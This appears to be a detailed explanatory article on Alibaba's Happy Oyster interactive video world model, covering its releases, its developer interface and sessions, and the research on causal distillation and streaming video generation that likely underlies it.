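# Happy Oyster, Alibaba's interactive world model

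## What a world model is and what Alibaba released

Happy Oyster (Alibaba writes HappyOyster) is an AI model that generates video and lets the user steer it while it plays. The Chinese technology company Alibaba opened it to early testers in April 2026 and released version 1.0 in June. A user types a description or supplies a picture and, once the opening scene appears, either moves through it or changes it with instructions. Alibaba calls it a world model, the usual term for a model that predicts how an environment will change, given its past and the actions taken in it.

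In an early trial, a reviewer for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 gave Happy Oyster a dream about speeding down a city avenue on a skateboard (*我把昨晚的梦输入AI，它居然直接把我拉进去玩儿了一把？*, 2026). The model generated the avenue and the rider. The reviewer then used the controls to move forward, change direction, speed up and jump, and the video continued accordingly, although nobody had built the avenue beforehand or programmed the jump.

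Alibaba does not appear to have published a technical report on the model. Public information about how it works comes from a short launch text, developer documentation, and press articles that largely repeat the company's account. The rest is inference from published systems of the same kind.

### Predicting the next observation

The definition of a world model fits on one line:

o(t+1) ~ f( o(≤t), a(≤t) )

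Suppose the screen shows a rainy street and the player holds down W, the key for walking forward. The letter t counts time steps. The observation o(t) is what the screen shows at step t, and o(≤t) is everything it has shown up to then. The action a(t) is the player's input at that step, here "W is down", and a(≤t) also includes all earlier inputs. The model, f, is a trained neural network. The tilde means "drawn from". Many next pictures are possible, f makes some more probable than others, and the system draws one. The picture drawn is o(t+1), which here shows the same street from slightly further along. If the player had turned the camera left instead, f would have given a higher probability to pictures in which the street slides to the right.

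An action can have several parts. The documentation from fal, a company that hosts AI models for developers, gives a command for walking forward while turning the view to the right. The command has separate fields for movement, rotation and interaction, and setting a field to "None" releases it.

The formula includes the whole past because the current picture, o(t), does not show the whole scene. If a door is behind the player, only earlier pictures show what colour it was. After the opening scene, nearly all the pictures in o(≤t) are the model's own output, so an error at one step becomes part of the input for the next. The resulting gradual loss of image quality or scene structure is called drift.

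新智元's *阿里又放大招！一句话，造一个能走进去的世界* (2026), published on the day of the June release, gives a slightly different version, in which the current state plus the user's action gives the next state. A state is a summary of the situation, whereas an observation is only what the screen shows. The two versions agree if the summary keeps everything about the past that is relevant to the future. According to 新智元, Happy Oyster keeps such a summary, updates it after each stretch of video and passes it on to the next, though no independent source confirms this.

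The definition of a world model doesn't require its predictions to be good. A system that let a dropped glass hang in the air would still be a world model, only a poor one. The financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *HappyOyster 1.0来了，现已登陆百炼，开启灰测* that the model has learned the rules by which physical states change, which is a much stronger claim than "Happy Oyster is a world model".

A world model can predict things other than pictures, such as the readings of a robot's touch sensors. Happy Oyster is an interactive video world model, a narrower class that predicts the next stretch of video. It also generates sound to go with the video.

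### Finished clips, game engines and steerable video

A text-to-video model takes a prompt and returns a whole clip, so its formula has no action term a. Alibaba also sells a model of this kind, HappyHorse. According to fal's documentation, its clips last 3 to 15 seconds, and the example output is a five-second file of 120 frames. A customer who wants the character to turn left must write a new prompt and wait for another clip. 量子位 calls such models one-way tickets. Alibaba Cloud's launch text also contrasts this sequence of prompt, wait and clip with a process that takes instructions throughout.

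Games have responded to key presses for decades using a different method. Heyn's *How To Create Games With AI*, a guide published by fal, simplifies the process to three steps in which the player presses a button, the game engine updates the state of the game, and the graphics engine draws the next frame. The state is a set of stored numbers, including the position of every object. If the character walks at 1.5 metres per second and the engine updates 60 times a second, holding down W moves the character 2.5 centimetres per update. The engine then stops the character if the new position overlaps a wall. The wall remains there when the player turns away because its coordinates stay in the computer's memory.

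This reliability requires labour. Conventional game development needs people to produce assets, animation, physics and programming, according to *AlayaWorld* (2026), a technical report on another interactive video world model. The report presents video world models as a way to skip that work and generate the environment from the user's input.

When a Happy Oyster player presses W, the model predicts what a step forward would look like. The character stops at a wall only if the model has learned that people in videos stop at walls. If the player looks away from the wall and back, the model has to generate it again, using the earlier video as a guide. Even Heyn, who works for a company that was selling access to the model, concedes that its worlds lack the consistency, control and depth of traditional games. That seems right, because a video model only tends to follow the rules that a game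 engine would enforce.

### Video that looks three-dimensional

Happy Oyster gives the user video that looks three-dimensional, as a film of a street does. No public documentation describes exportable geometry, meaning a file that records where the surfaces are. Press reports often misleadingly describe the product as a generator of 3D worlds. CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches Happy Oyster world model for real-time 3D creation* refers to "dynamic three-dimensional environments", and Telecomlive's *Meet Happy Oyster* refers to "playable 3D worlds".

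fal's reference page *Happy Oyster* categorizes the model as "video-to-video". A developer who creates a world receives an identifier, a status, a title, the mode and an image of the first frame. During a session the developer's application receives live video, and afterwards it can fetch a recording. IT之家's *阿里“快乐生蚝”上线，一句话生成可玩世界* (2026), a report on Alibaba's own developer service, likewise mentions only video exports. The fal documentation calls a world "durable" because a developer can return to it later with the same identifier, but it does not explain what the servers store under that identifier.

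Other products do provide geometry. TanStack's *World Generation*, the manual for a software library that connects to several such services, distinguishes live worlds, such as Happy Oyster's, from finished 3D worlds. Its example of a finished world comes from World Labs' model Marble, which can return meshes (surfaces made of small polygons) and splats. Splats come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which stores a scene as many soft coloured blobs in space that can be drawn from any viewpoint. 新智元 names Marble as a rival of Happy Oyster, which shows how loosely the industry uses the term "world model".

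Happy Oyster may still use some three-dimensional representation internally, but Alibaba has not said whether it does. A game studio has no documented way to load a street from Happy Oyster into its engine. Tencent built HY-World 2.0, which came out on the same day as Happy Oyster's April preview, to create worlds that studios can load into their engines.

### Latents, diffusion and attention

Latent states, attention and diffusion recur in accounts of how such video is generated. Alibaba Cloud's launch text mentions none of them, only training on long videos and a "natively multimodal architecture", which handles several kinds of input in one model. 新智元 mentions a latent state and attention but not diffusion. Happy Oyster probably uses diffusion, as most published video generators do, but this is an inference.

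A latent is a compressed numerical form of video. One frame at 720p, the resolution Alibaba gave for the April preview's Directing mode, has 1,280 by 720 pixels with three colour values each, or about 2.8 million numbers. At 24 frames a second, that is about 66 million numbers per second, far too many for a large network to process directly. So a smaller network, the encoder, compresses the video into a latent, and a decoder later turns the latent back into pixels. A common design shrinks each side of the picture eightfold, merges four frames into one and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. This reduces four frames from about 11 million numbers to 230,400, a factor of 48. Alibaba has not published the corresponding figures for Happy Oyster.

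Diffusion is a way to generate a latent out of random noise. During training, the system takes the latent x of a real video and mixes it with noise n:

z = (1 − s) · x + s · n

At s = 0 the mixture z is the clean latent, and at s = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives z, s and any guidance, such as a prompt, and learns to estimate the clean latent. To generate something new, the system starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the clean latent, moves a little way towards that estimate and repeats. The starting noise supplies the random draw in the world-model formula, so different noise leads to a different result. In an interactive model, the guidance includes the earlier video and the latest control signal, which is any key press, text or image from the user.

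The repetition takes time. If one pass through the network took a tenth of a second, fifty would take five seconds. Someone waiting for a clip can tolerate that delay, but it is too long for someone who has just pressed "jump" and expects an immediate response.

Attention is the operation that lets one part of the video influence another. For each position in the latent, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares one position's query with the keys of the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. When a door comes back into view, the positions that now show it can give most of their weight to the positions that showed it earlier. This works only while the earlier positions are still available, and keeping them takes a lot of computation. If every position attends to every other, a video twice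 as long needs four times as many comparisons. A live system can at least avoid recomputing the keys and values for video it has already generated by storing them in an attention cache.

### The releases of 2026

Alibaba announced Happy Oyster on 16 April 2026. CnTechPost reported that the product had entered closed beta, which Alibaba Cloud called an Early Access program. Alibaba Token Hub (ATH), a business group Alibaba had formed the month before, made the product. The April preview already had two modes, Wandering for exploration and Directing for changing a running video.

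Version 1.0 followed on 17 June. Wandering became Adventure and gained more actions, and the Chinese website let people register with a phone number. 新智元 traced the name Happy Oyster to the saying "the world is your oyster", which comes from Shakespeare. It also reported an official estimate that developers would get access in early July.

That access came on 19 July, through Alibaba Cloud's model platform Bailian. 每日经济新闻's *阿里云百炼正式上线HappyOyster 1.0* (2026), which cites Alibaba Cloud's official account, describes it as a 灰测, a limited test before general release. Alibaba supplied software kits for Android, iOS and the web. According to IT之家, developers manage their worlds on the server side through a programming interface, while the kits handle the video connection and the user's input.

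The record after July is incomplete. Heyn's undated guide presents Happy Oyster as the first playable world model on fal, but fal has since marked the model's documentation "This model is no longer supported". fal's *Alibaba*, a catalogue page with a sale banner that ends on 1 December, omits Happy Oyster and lists a different Alibaba world model, ABot-World-0, with no statement that one replaced the other. This evidence concerns a single reseller and does not show that Alibaba withdrew the model. TanStack's *Reactor* still lists both modes of Happy Oyster under another host, Reactor, although a listing in a software manual is weak evidence that the service is running. It is unclear whether Alibaba has released a version after 1.0.

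### Happy Oyster and HappyHorse

Some coverage mistakenly treats Happy Oyster and HappyHorse as one model. Telecomlive, for example, wrote that Happy Oyster had gone viral earlier under the pseudonym HappyHorse-1.0, when it topped the text-to-video and image-to-video rankings of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The two are easy to confuse because they have similar names and come from the same innovation department within ATH.

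CnTechPost listed Happy Oyster and HappyHorse as two products on the day of the April launch and described HappyHorse as the earlier one. 每日经济新闻 reported in a 20 April headline that HappyHorse would open for testing on 27 April, eleven days after Happy Oyster. At fal, the two had separate addresses, and HappyHorse returned a finished clip while Happy Oyster returned a live session. HappyHorse's place in the rankings is no evidence about the quality of Happy Oyster, because a ranking of finished clips cannot measure how well a model responds to a key press.

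## How a user builds a world and steers it

The fullest public account of a Happy Oyster session is the developer documentation from fal, a company that resold the model. The documentation covers fal's service and gives no version number, but its mode names, Adventure and Directing, match those of version 1.0. According to IT之家, Alibaba's own developer service splits the work between server and app in much the same way, so sessions there probably work similarly.

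### From prompt to live video

Suppose a developer builds an app around fal's example prompt, "A detective adventure in a rainy cyberpunk city". The app's server sends fal the prompt and the mode. Text alone is enough, but the developer can add a first frame, which fixes how the opening looks, and further reference pictures. For Adventure mode, fal's reference page also lists an option for separate descriptions and pictures of the scene and the character, so the developer could supply a photograph of a street and a drawing of a detective without first merging them into one image. The developer can also use an existing world as the template for a new one.

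Building the world takes about 30 to 120 seconds, and fal does not explain what the system does in that time. The server checks every few seconds whether the status has changed from "generating" to "ready" or "failed". 新智元 says an ordinary generated clip takes tens of seconds, so Happy Oyster is no quicker to start. The user saves time afterwards, because changing direction doesn't require another wait.

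fal calls one live visit to a world a "travel". To begin one, the server exchanges its permanent fal key for a ticket that works once and a token that soon expires, and passes both to the user's browser. The browser then connects directly to what fal calls the world engine, which sends the video over WebRTC, a standard that browsers also use for video calls. The permanent key stays on the server because anyone can inspect what a web page holds. A thief who copied the token could use it only until it ran out.

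In the example, the token lasts 60 seconds, and the app can replace it without interrupting the video. fal gives inconsistent advice on token length. In the walkthrough, it recommends short tokens because it bills for all the granted seconds when it issues a token. In the description of the renewal command, it recommends the maximum and sets a default of 1,800 seconds. A developer who followed that advice might pay for 30 minutes to show a one-minute walk.

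While the video plays, the app contacts fal about every five seconds to show that the user is still there. If it stops doing so for too long, the session expires and fal ends the travel. The app cannot resume an expired session and must start a new one. When a travel ends normally, fal assembles a replay that the app can download.

### Moving through a world in Adventure mode

The app sends an Adventure command, which has fields for movement, rotation and interaction, only when a setting changes. Each setting stays in force until the app replaces or releases it. If a player holds W for ten seconds, the app sends two messages, one when the player presses the key and one when they release it. The values in fal's example, "Front" and "Mouse_Right", don't specify a speed, distance or angle, so the model determines how far the detective walks in those ten seconds.

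According to Heyn, a player on fal's page for trying the model walks with W, A, S and D, sprints with Shift, jumps with Space, fights with F and looks around with the arrow keys. 新智元 also lists crouching, driving vehicles and using weapons among the actions in version 1.0. Some actions depend on the scene. When 量子位's reviewer led a boy up to a horse-drawn carriage, a command for riding the horse became available, and a world with a car had commands for headlights and a horn. Alibaba has not published how the product chooses these options.

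Both Chinese outlets go further and describe the range of actions as open. 量子位 says that button presses and ordinary language enter the model through one shared interface, so a user can tell it to mount a horse even if no one has defined that action beforehand. The interface fal documents is narrower. Adventure mode takes movement commands and only Directing mode takes free text, so a player has no documented way to type a request for the detective to pick a lock during an Adventure session. The model may well accept more than this, but developers can build only on what the product exposes.

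新智元 writes that the player can switch between first and third person at will. fal requires users to choose one before the world is built, and its documentation has no command for changing it later. Either 新智元 meant choosing at the start, or Alibaba's own website has a control that fal lacked.

The first frame matters in third person because it sets the camera's position relative to the character. Heyn recommends a picture taken from just behind the character's shoulder, because the character will be walking away from the camera. Heyn made such pictures with a separate image model, then gave Happy Oyster each picture and the prompt that produced it.

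### Changing the story in Directing mode

In Directing mode, the user types what should happen next, such as "A giant robotic dinosaur suddenly appears" (fal's example). Before the world is built, the developer chooses a resolution of 480p or 720p, and can set the camera movement to stable or fast and the narrative to calm, normal or dramatic. The developer can submit a script with a list of subjects and up to 45 acts instead of a single prompt.

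量子位's reviewer started with a scene of two people arguing fiercely on a stage. After about twenty seconds, the reviewer typed an instruction for them to suddenly let go of their anger and embrace. Their expressions softened, and they turned towards each other and hugged. Their faces, clothes and hair stayed the same. The reviewer then described going back to the argument and giving a different instruction, or continuing from one point in two different ways.

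To go back, the user pauses the video and gives a time in seconds. Playback can resume only at four-second intervals, and fal warns that the server may round the time down, so a request for second 22 might resume at second 20. The server's reply includes the position it used. A user can therefore replay a scene but can't pick the exact gesture or word to resume from.

Forty-five acts of four seconds each would last 180 seconds, the three-minute limit Alibaba gave for directed video. Each act in a script may therefore correspond to one block of generated video, though fal does not state how long an act lasts.

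According to 新智元, Happy Oyster keeps the original version when a user goes back and tries something else. fal documents the rewind but no separate command for branching, though a developer can still produce a second ending by rewinding and sending a new instruction. It is unclear whether the replay would then show the first ending, the second or both.

### Stated limits and what changed in version 1.0

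The April figures come from Alibaba Cloud's launch text, *Alibaba Launches HappyOyster*. The version 1.0 figures come mainly from 新智元 and IT之家, and the resolutions come from fal.

| | April preview | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Wandering mode, no stated duration | Adventure mode, over one minute |
| Player's controls | Direction and camera movement | Also sprinting, crouching, jumping, attacking, vehicles and weapons |
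| Directed video | Up to three minutes at 720p | Characters keep their appearance for three minutes; 480p or 720p on fal |
| Ways to direct | Text, voice and images | Text, plus pictures that fix a character's appearance |
| Pausing, rewinding and branching | Not mentioned | Available |

Alibaba's "up to three minutes" is a maximum, but its "over one minute" for exploration is only a minimum, and it has not given a maximum for that mode. The June coverage mentions three minutes only as how long a character stays recognisable, so it does not confirm that the April maximum still applied. According to fal's documentation, a travel can complete without the user ending it, but fal doesn't give the length at which this happens. The documentation's 1,800-second default applies to the token, so it isn't evidence that the model can generate half an hour of video.

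量子位 presents rewinding and branching as upgrades in version 1.0. That is probably right, although the April preview may have had them even though the launch text doesn't mention them. It is also unclear whether users can control the world by voice. Alibaba Cloud wrote in April that users could step in with text, voice or images at any moment. In July, IT之家 mentioned only written instructions, and the instruction command on fal also takes only text, though an app could transcribe speech before sending it. Developers on fal can supply images when they create the world, but there is no documented way to add one to a running video.

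### What a "durable" world keeps

A player can use a world's identifier to return to it later. fal calls such a world durable but does not promise in its documentation that the player's changes, such as a smashed noodle stall in the rainy city, will remain.

The record that fal returns for a world has no field for the player's position or for anything that happened during a visit, and no documented command saves the altered street back into the world. Every travel therefore probably starts again from the original opening scene, with the stall intact. Heyn also concedes that a Happy Oyster world differs from a game with "persistent game state".

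The streets beyond the opening scene may also change between visits, because the model generates them as the player walks and each prediction involves a random draw. One visitor could turn a corner and find a canal where another finds a market square. Some systems let a developer fix the random numbers so that a run can be repeated, but fal lists no such setting for Happy Oyster. 量子位 reports that a creator can share a world by link and that friends who open it see the complete world. The shared record supports that for the opening scene, but the review describes no test of the places further on.

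新智元 attributes pausing and rewinding to a saved summary of the world's state. Alibaba could in principle also keep that summary for the next session, but neither Alibaba nor fal documents doing this. Scene memory, meaning whether the model can show a place again within a single session, is a separate question.

### Screening and watermarks

fal runs prompts and reference pictures through a safety checker before it creates a world. The command for sending an instruction to a running video has the same safety setting, which is on by default. Customers with authorisation can request "relaxed screening" in both places. fal does not define "relaxed", list the forbidden content or explain who qualifies. The setting is absent from the earlier input list on fal's reference page, so the company probably added it after the model's arrival.

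The check may not cover all live instructions. The documented setting is part of a command that a developer's server sends through fal. For ordinary interactive use, fal advises developers to send instructions from the browser with the world engine's own software, which connects directly to the engine. The engine may screen those instructions itself, but the documentation doesn't mention it. It also doesn't mention any check on the generated pictures, and a check on the request alone would miss an objectionable scene that came from a harmless sentence.

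The replay comes in four versions, which are the original, one with a watermark, one with the instructions, and one with both. The instructions presumably appear as text on the video, which would show viewers what the user asked for. fal does not explain whether the watermark is a visible logo or a hidden signal. Its sample code downloads the original, so a developer who copies the sample gets a video without the added watermark, and later viewers can't rely on a mark to recognise it as generated.

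### What the hands-on tests are worth

Heyn runs search-engine marketing at fal, so the guide also serves as advertising. The guide's examples are an open-world action game, a car race on a snowy mountain and a cartoon race with a bear on a motorcycle. It is useful because it includes the full prompts, which anyone with access could have tried. It does not report how many attempts each game took, and it gives the same identifier for the snow race and the bear race, so the identifier must be wrong for at least one of them.

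The bear race is also a game mostly in appearance. Heyn's prompt asks for a small map and a lap counter that reads "3/3". A game engine would count the laps, but Happy Oyster has no documented way to count them, so the "3/3" is part of the picture, like the palm trees. It might stay at 3/3 for the whole race or turn into something else.

The reviews in 新智元 and 量子位 are not independent of each other, though as far as the articles show, the reviewers do not work for a seller of the model. Both compare the saved state to a note passed between relay runners and a character's stored appearance to an identity card, and they list the same four technical strengths in the same order. The simplest explanation is that both drew on material from Alibaba. Both are enthusiastic throughout and report no failed attempts, so they are unlikely to be full accounts of testing a new generative model.

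Their examples still show what the product can do when it works well. 新智元's reviewer had a character open the door of a vintage car, get in and drive away, which takes several connected actions. In a dungeon, a character used a torch and the lighting changed with it. 量子位's reviewer repeated the same actions several times in one meadow and noticed that the boy's posture differed each time. The reviewer took this as proof that the model was generating the movement instead of playing a stored animation. It is decent evidence, but it also means that the same key does not reliably produce the same movement, which would bother a player trying to time a jump.

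None of these reviewers measured the delay between a key press and the response. Alibaba Cloud claims that the world responds "immediately" but gives no figure. fal advertises an end-to-end delay of less than 50 milliseconds on the page for *World Model Accelerator*, its hosting system for such models. That figure describes fal's infrastructure in general, and the page does not mention Happy Oyster. Happy Oyster's video came straight from the world engine, so fal's figure can't replace a measurement.

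### Where the model is available

fal's notice that it no longer supports the model was in place by early November 2026. Later that month Heyn's guide still offered Happy Oyster there, but by early December the model's former address led to the general fal page about hosting. The notice deserves more weight than the guide, because it concerns the service itself and a marketing article can easily stay online after an offer ends. A developer starting now should assume that fal no longer provides the model.

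Reactor is the more promising route outside Alibaba, but the only evidence for it so far is its listing in TanStack's manual. After connecting to Reactor, an app creates a world and then starts a travel, the same two stages as on fal. TanStack labels its whole world-generation feature experimental.

Alibaba itself offers Happy Oyster to individual users through its website and to developers through Bailian. 每日经济新闻 reported in July that the Bailian service was in a limited test, and it is unclear whether Alibaba has since opened it to everyone.

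## How the video is generated while the user plays

Alibaba has described only in outline how Happy Oyster generates video. At the April launch, CnTechPost reported that a "streaming generative world model" powers the product. A streaming model produces video in short consecutive blocks, each conditioned on earlier blocks and the latest input. According to Alibaba Cloud, text, navigation actions and images go directly into the model's "foundation", so instructions affect the video as it is generated. 新智元 mentioned a latent state, and IT之家 wrote that the model outputs sound and picture together.

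Alibaba has not disclosed the model's size, its hardware, or anything about its training data beyond "expansive, long-form video datasets". Even *LongForcing* (2026), a paper on long video generation from Alibaba's AMAP division, has a dash for Happy Oyster's size in a comparison that gives the size of every open model. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, treats Happy Oyster as a black box. Another benchmark, *WBench* (2026), describes a streaming architecture with low latency. That description deserves little weight, because *WBench* contradicts Alibaba's own account of the model's modes by assigning the W, A, S and D keys to Directing mode and saying that the model explores by itself in Wandering mode.

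Published systems show how such a product can work. This section mainly uses LingBot-World 2.0, an open model from Ant Group with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It also uses Matrix-Game 2.0, a smaller open model from Skywork AI, because its paper covers key presses and speed in detail.

### One step of the loop

*AlayaWorld* lists the steps its model repeats each time it extends the video. The system first reads the intended camera path and any new text, then gathers context from the earlier video. Using the context and these inputs, it generates a new block of latents from noise. A decoder turns the latents into pictures for the player, while the system stores the new block as context for later ones.

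The generator works on latents throughout because they are much smaller than the raw video. With the 48-fold compression described earlier, a 16-frame block of 720p video has about 0.9 million values instead of 44 million. These figures are illustrative for Happy Oyster, but Matrix-Game 2.0 compresses video eightfold in both height and width and fourfold in time, so each of its "latent frames" stands for four frames of video.

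### Training a model to look only backwards

Most large video generators are bidirectional, meaning every frame can attend to every other frame, including later ones. This works well for a finished clip, but in a live session the first frame would depend on the eightieth, which should depend on a key the player has not pressed yet.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions*, the report on LingBot-World 2.0, therefore split the probability of a whole video into one factor per step. For three blocks x₁, x₂, x₃ and control signals a₁, a₂, a₃, it becomes:

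p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | a₁, a₂, a₃) = p(x₁ | a₁) · p(x₂ | x₁, a₁, a₂) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, a₁, a₂, a₃)

Each factor is the world-model formula with a block of video in place of a single picture. No factor depends on anything from the future. The network enforces this with an attention mask, a table of which positions may attend to which.

During training, the network receives clean earlier video and a noisy version of what comes next. Gao and colleagues mix the clean latent x with noise n as described earlier, but train the network to predict the difference n − x instead of x. Subtracting s times that difference from the mixture z recovers x.

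As the history grew longer, this training made the network rely more on copying from it and less on predicting what would happen next, and picture quality fell. Gao and colleagues countered this by adding some ordinary bidirectional training alongside the backward-looking kind. They report that the mixture reduced this overfitting and eased the change from one kind of model to the other.

The captions need the same treatment as the frames. If a clip starts sunny and ends in a snowstorm, a caption for the whole clip would reveal the snow to the network while it was learning to generate the opening. Gao and colleagues instead wrote a caption for each block and removed any wording that revealed later events. This also matches live use, where a player's instruction arrives partway through the video and applies from then on.

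### Cutting the number of denoising steps

A model that generates each frame using only earlier ones can accept live input, but it may still be far too slow. In *Causal Forcing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed several models on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Wan2.1, a bidirectional model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced 0.78 frames a second after a 103-second wait for the first frame. SkyReels-V2, a model of the same size that generates video in sequence, was slower, at 0.49 frames a second after a 112-second wait.

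The main speedup comes from distillation, in which a slow "teacher" model is used to train a "student" that reaches a similar result in far fewer steps. *AlayaWorld* reports cutting the denoising steps per block from about 30 to four. The distilled models in Zhu and colleagues' test ran at 17 frames a second with a delay of 0.69 seconds, about 22 times the speed of Wan2.1.

LingBot-World 2.0 begins with a method called consistency distillation. The teacher moves from noise to a clean latent along a path of many small steps. The student, G, sees two neighbouring points on that path, z at noise level s and z′ at the slightly lower level s′, and learns to give the same answer for both:

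G(z, s) ≈ G(z′, s′)

At the clean end of the path, the correct answer is the point itself. Training the student to give the same answer at neighbouring points extends that answer back, point by point, towards pure noise. A well-trained student can then go from noise almost to the end in one step.

In practice, a few jumps give a better picture than one. *Deep Forcing* (2025) describes a common four-step schedule on a scale where 1,000 means pure noise. The student starts at 1,000 and estimates the clean block. The system then mixes fresh noise into that estimate at level 750, and the student estimates again. After two more rounds, at 500 and 250, the last estimate becomes the block. In *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), the network then processes the finished block once more to store its keys and values in the attention cache for later blocks.

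### Why the teacher should look backwards too

Zhu and colleagues found a flaw in using a bidirectional model as the teacher for a backward-looking student, a shortcut that appeals to developers because many of them start from a good bidirectional model. They studied a simpler form of distillation in which the student is given a noisy frame from the teacher's path and must reproduce the teacher's clean frame directly.

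A bidirectional teacher uses the noise in later frames to decide what the current frame looks like. The student cannot see those later frames. Suppose that two of the teacher's videos look the same to the student so far, but a pedestrian steps left in one and right in the other. The student has one input and two correct answers. Training penalises the squared error, so its best response is the average of the two, which is a faint pedestrian on each side of the pavement. In symbols, the student learns

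G(z) = E[x | z]

where z now stands for everything the student can see and E for an average over all the clean frames x that fit it. Such an average generally isn't a picture that could occur in a real video, and it looks blurred.

Causal Forcing, Zhu and colleagues' remedy, adds a stage to train a slow model that uses only past frames. This model then serves as the teacher for the fast one. The teacher and student now use the same history, so each noisy frame corresponds to a single clean frame.

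To test this, the researchers trained students from each of the two starting points, using the same final stage of training. Starting from the backward-looking teacher raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 56 and the score for amount of motion from 24 to 68. The gains were smaller against the published version of Self Forcing, an earlier method that starts from a bidirectional teacher. Instruction following rose from 48 to 56 and motion from 57 to 68, with no loss of speed. The argument is convincing because the mathematics predicts the blur that appears in the videos. It is less certain how much an interactive product would benefit, since the tests used text prompts and five-second clips, and the user study had only ten participants.

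Later systems take the same route. LingBot-World 2.0 trains a backward-looking model before distillation. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) keeps the three stages but uses consistency distillation for the middle one, which avoids generating and storing the teacher's paths in advance. The earlier Matrix-Game 2.0, released in August 2025, still used a bidirectional teacher at this stage.

### Training on the model's own output

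The backward-looking teacher learned to continue real video, a method called teacher forcing. During play there is no real video, so the model continues from its own output. If it makes a neon sign in the rainy street slightly too bright, the next block may come out brighter still, because the signs in its training histories all had the right brightness. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) calls this gap between the histories in training and those in use "exposure bias".

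One older remedy, diffusion forcing, adds random noise to the real history so that the network gets used to imperfect input. *Causal-rCM* (2026) objects that the network's actual errors, such as an overexposed sign, don't look like random noise. Zhu and colleagues found that diffusion forcing scored worse than plain teacher forcing on a measure of visual quality (1.58 against 3.34).

Self Forcing, which Xun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the problem more directly. During training, the student generates a first block, stores it, generates a second block from the first, and so on, as it will in use. The resulting video is then scored. An overexposed sign in the second block becomes part of the history for the third, so the student trains on the situations its own mistakes create.

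It is harder to say what the right answer is for such a video, because no real recording continues from the student's invented street. The usual solution is distribution matching distillation, which needs no recording. The system adds noise to the student's video and gives the result, z, to two other networks. One of them, R, knows what real video looks like. The other, F, trains continuously on the student's output and so knows what the student's video looks like. Each estimates the clean video behind the noise, and the student moves in the direction

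R(z) − F(z)

The correction is the difference between R's and F's estimates, up to a scaling factor. If the student's wet pavements are always too smooth, F's estimate will also be smooth while R's will have texture, so the difference is the missing texture. When the student's videos are statistically the same as real ones, the two estimates agree and the correction is zero.

This stage needs no recorded video, so its designers can choose the key presses freely. He, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Matrix-game 2.0* that they could train on sequences that resemble what players do, whereas automatic scripts press keys at random.

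To save memory, Self Forcing treats the stored history as fixed during training. *Connected Self Forcing* explains that each block therefore learns only from its own result. If an error in block two ruins block five, the correction changes how the model generates block five but doesn't address the error in block two.

The practice runs are also short, lasting about five seconds in Self Forcing and Causal Forcing. *Rolling Forcing* reports that errors still build up severely beyond the length used in training. *LongForcing* extended the runs from 81 frames to 321 in a small interactive model and gained 23.9 points on a test of how well the model followed commands over 60 seconds. But a mismatch in the history can't be the whole explanation for drift, because according to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colour shifts and blur have appeared even after training removed that mismatch.

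If Happy Oyster uses diffusion, Alibaba has almost certainly distilled the model, because no undistilled model in Zhu and colleagues' test came close to running in real time. Alibaba has the expertise to do this, since *LongForcing* uses the three-stage method and *ABot-World-0* (2026), the paper on another Alibaba world model, also describes distilling a bidirectional teacher into a backward-looking student. Neither paper shows that the Happy Oyster team used the same method.

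### How keys, text and images enter a block

A network has to learn from examples what the W key does, and ordinary videos contain no record of key presses. He and colleagues solved this by generating much of their data in Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine. Automated characters walked through 3D scenes while the system recorded every key press and camera movement with its frame. A second system did the same inside an existing game. For real footage, *AlayaWorld* used software to estimate the camera's position in each frame.

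Matrix-Game 2.0 handles mouse and keyboard input differently. Mouse movement is continuous, so the model joins its values directly to the latent for the matching moment. Keys are either up or down, and they enter through cross-attention, in which positions in the video draw information from a separate list, here the list of keys. The model takes no text, so a player can walk and look around but can't request changes such as snow. He et al. removed text input because they wanted the model to learn from visual data and thought that language would bias it.

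LingBot-World 2.0 accepts only two live inputs, camera paths and text. When a player presses W, the system must convert the keypress into a camera path. For every pixel, six numbers describe the ray along which the camera sees that point, and the network uses them to rescale its internal values. Text enters through cross-attention, with one prompt per block. A command such as "fire an arrow" is not a camera path, so it must reach the model as text even if the player pressed a button.

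The encoder turns the opening image into a latent, which later blocks can attend to just as they attend to earlier video. Suppose a player in the rainy street holds W and asks for snow. The camera path determines how the view moves during the next block, the text determines what starts falling, and the earlier latents carry the colour of the neon sign. The text constrains the video least, because many different snowfalls would match it.

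LingBot-World 2.0 also suggests how Happy Oyster might produce buttons that depend on the scene, such as the horse-riding option that appeared when 量子位's reviewer approached a carriage. In Gao and colleagues' system, a separate image-understanding model takes the current frame, proposes events that fit the scene, and assigns each to a key. Pressing the key sends a description of the event to the video model. Alibaba may do something similar, though it could equally have trained a fixed set of actions and a detector for when to offer them.

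The research closest to Happy Oyster's makers is *World-in-Context* (2026), which Alibaba Token Hub published in October. It turns the controls into tokens (items in the sequence that the network processes) and places them before the video latents, so the same attention covers both controls and video. This fits Alibaba Cloud's remark about building control signals into the model's foundation. But the paper describes a separate five-billion-parameter model and came out six months after the April preview, so it is only weak evidence of how the product works.

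In its experiments, a version trained on actions alone followed movement commands 6.5 points more accurately than one trained on camera paths alone, but could produce visual artefacts. The camera version kept the scene more consistent but often failed to travel far enough. Training on both gave the best balance. The team also added a token for first or third person, which let the user change perspective during a video. After extra training on 500 examples, the switch succeeded in 93.8% of tests, compared with 6.25% when only the text described the perspective. 新智元's claim that Happy Oyster players can switch perspective at will is therefore technically plausible, although fal's version had no command for it.

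### Block length and delay

At 24 frames a second, a block of 16 frames lasts 0.67 seconds. The system needs the control signals for the whole block when it starts generating, because it denoises all the frames together. If the player presses "jump" just after generation starts, the command doesn't take effect until the next block. This is true even of Matrix-Game 2.0, which accepts a separate action for every frame. In live play the later actions haven't happened yet, so the system has to fill them in, most simply by repeating the keys the player is already holding. *WorldRoamBench* notes that HY-World 1.5, an earlier interactive model from Tencent, takes one action per latent frame, which makes its controls coarser than Matrix-Game 2.0's.

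The total delay has three parts:

delay = wait for the next block + time to generate it + time to decode and send it

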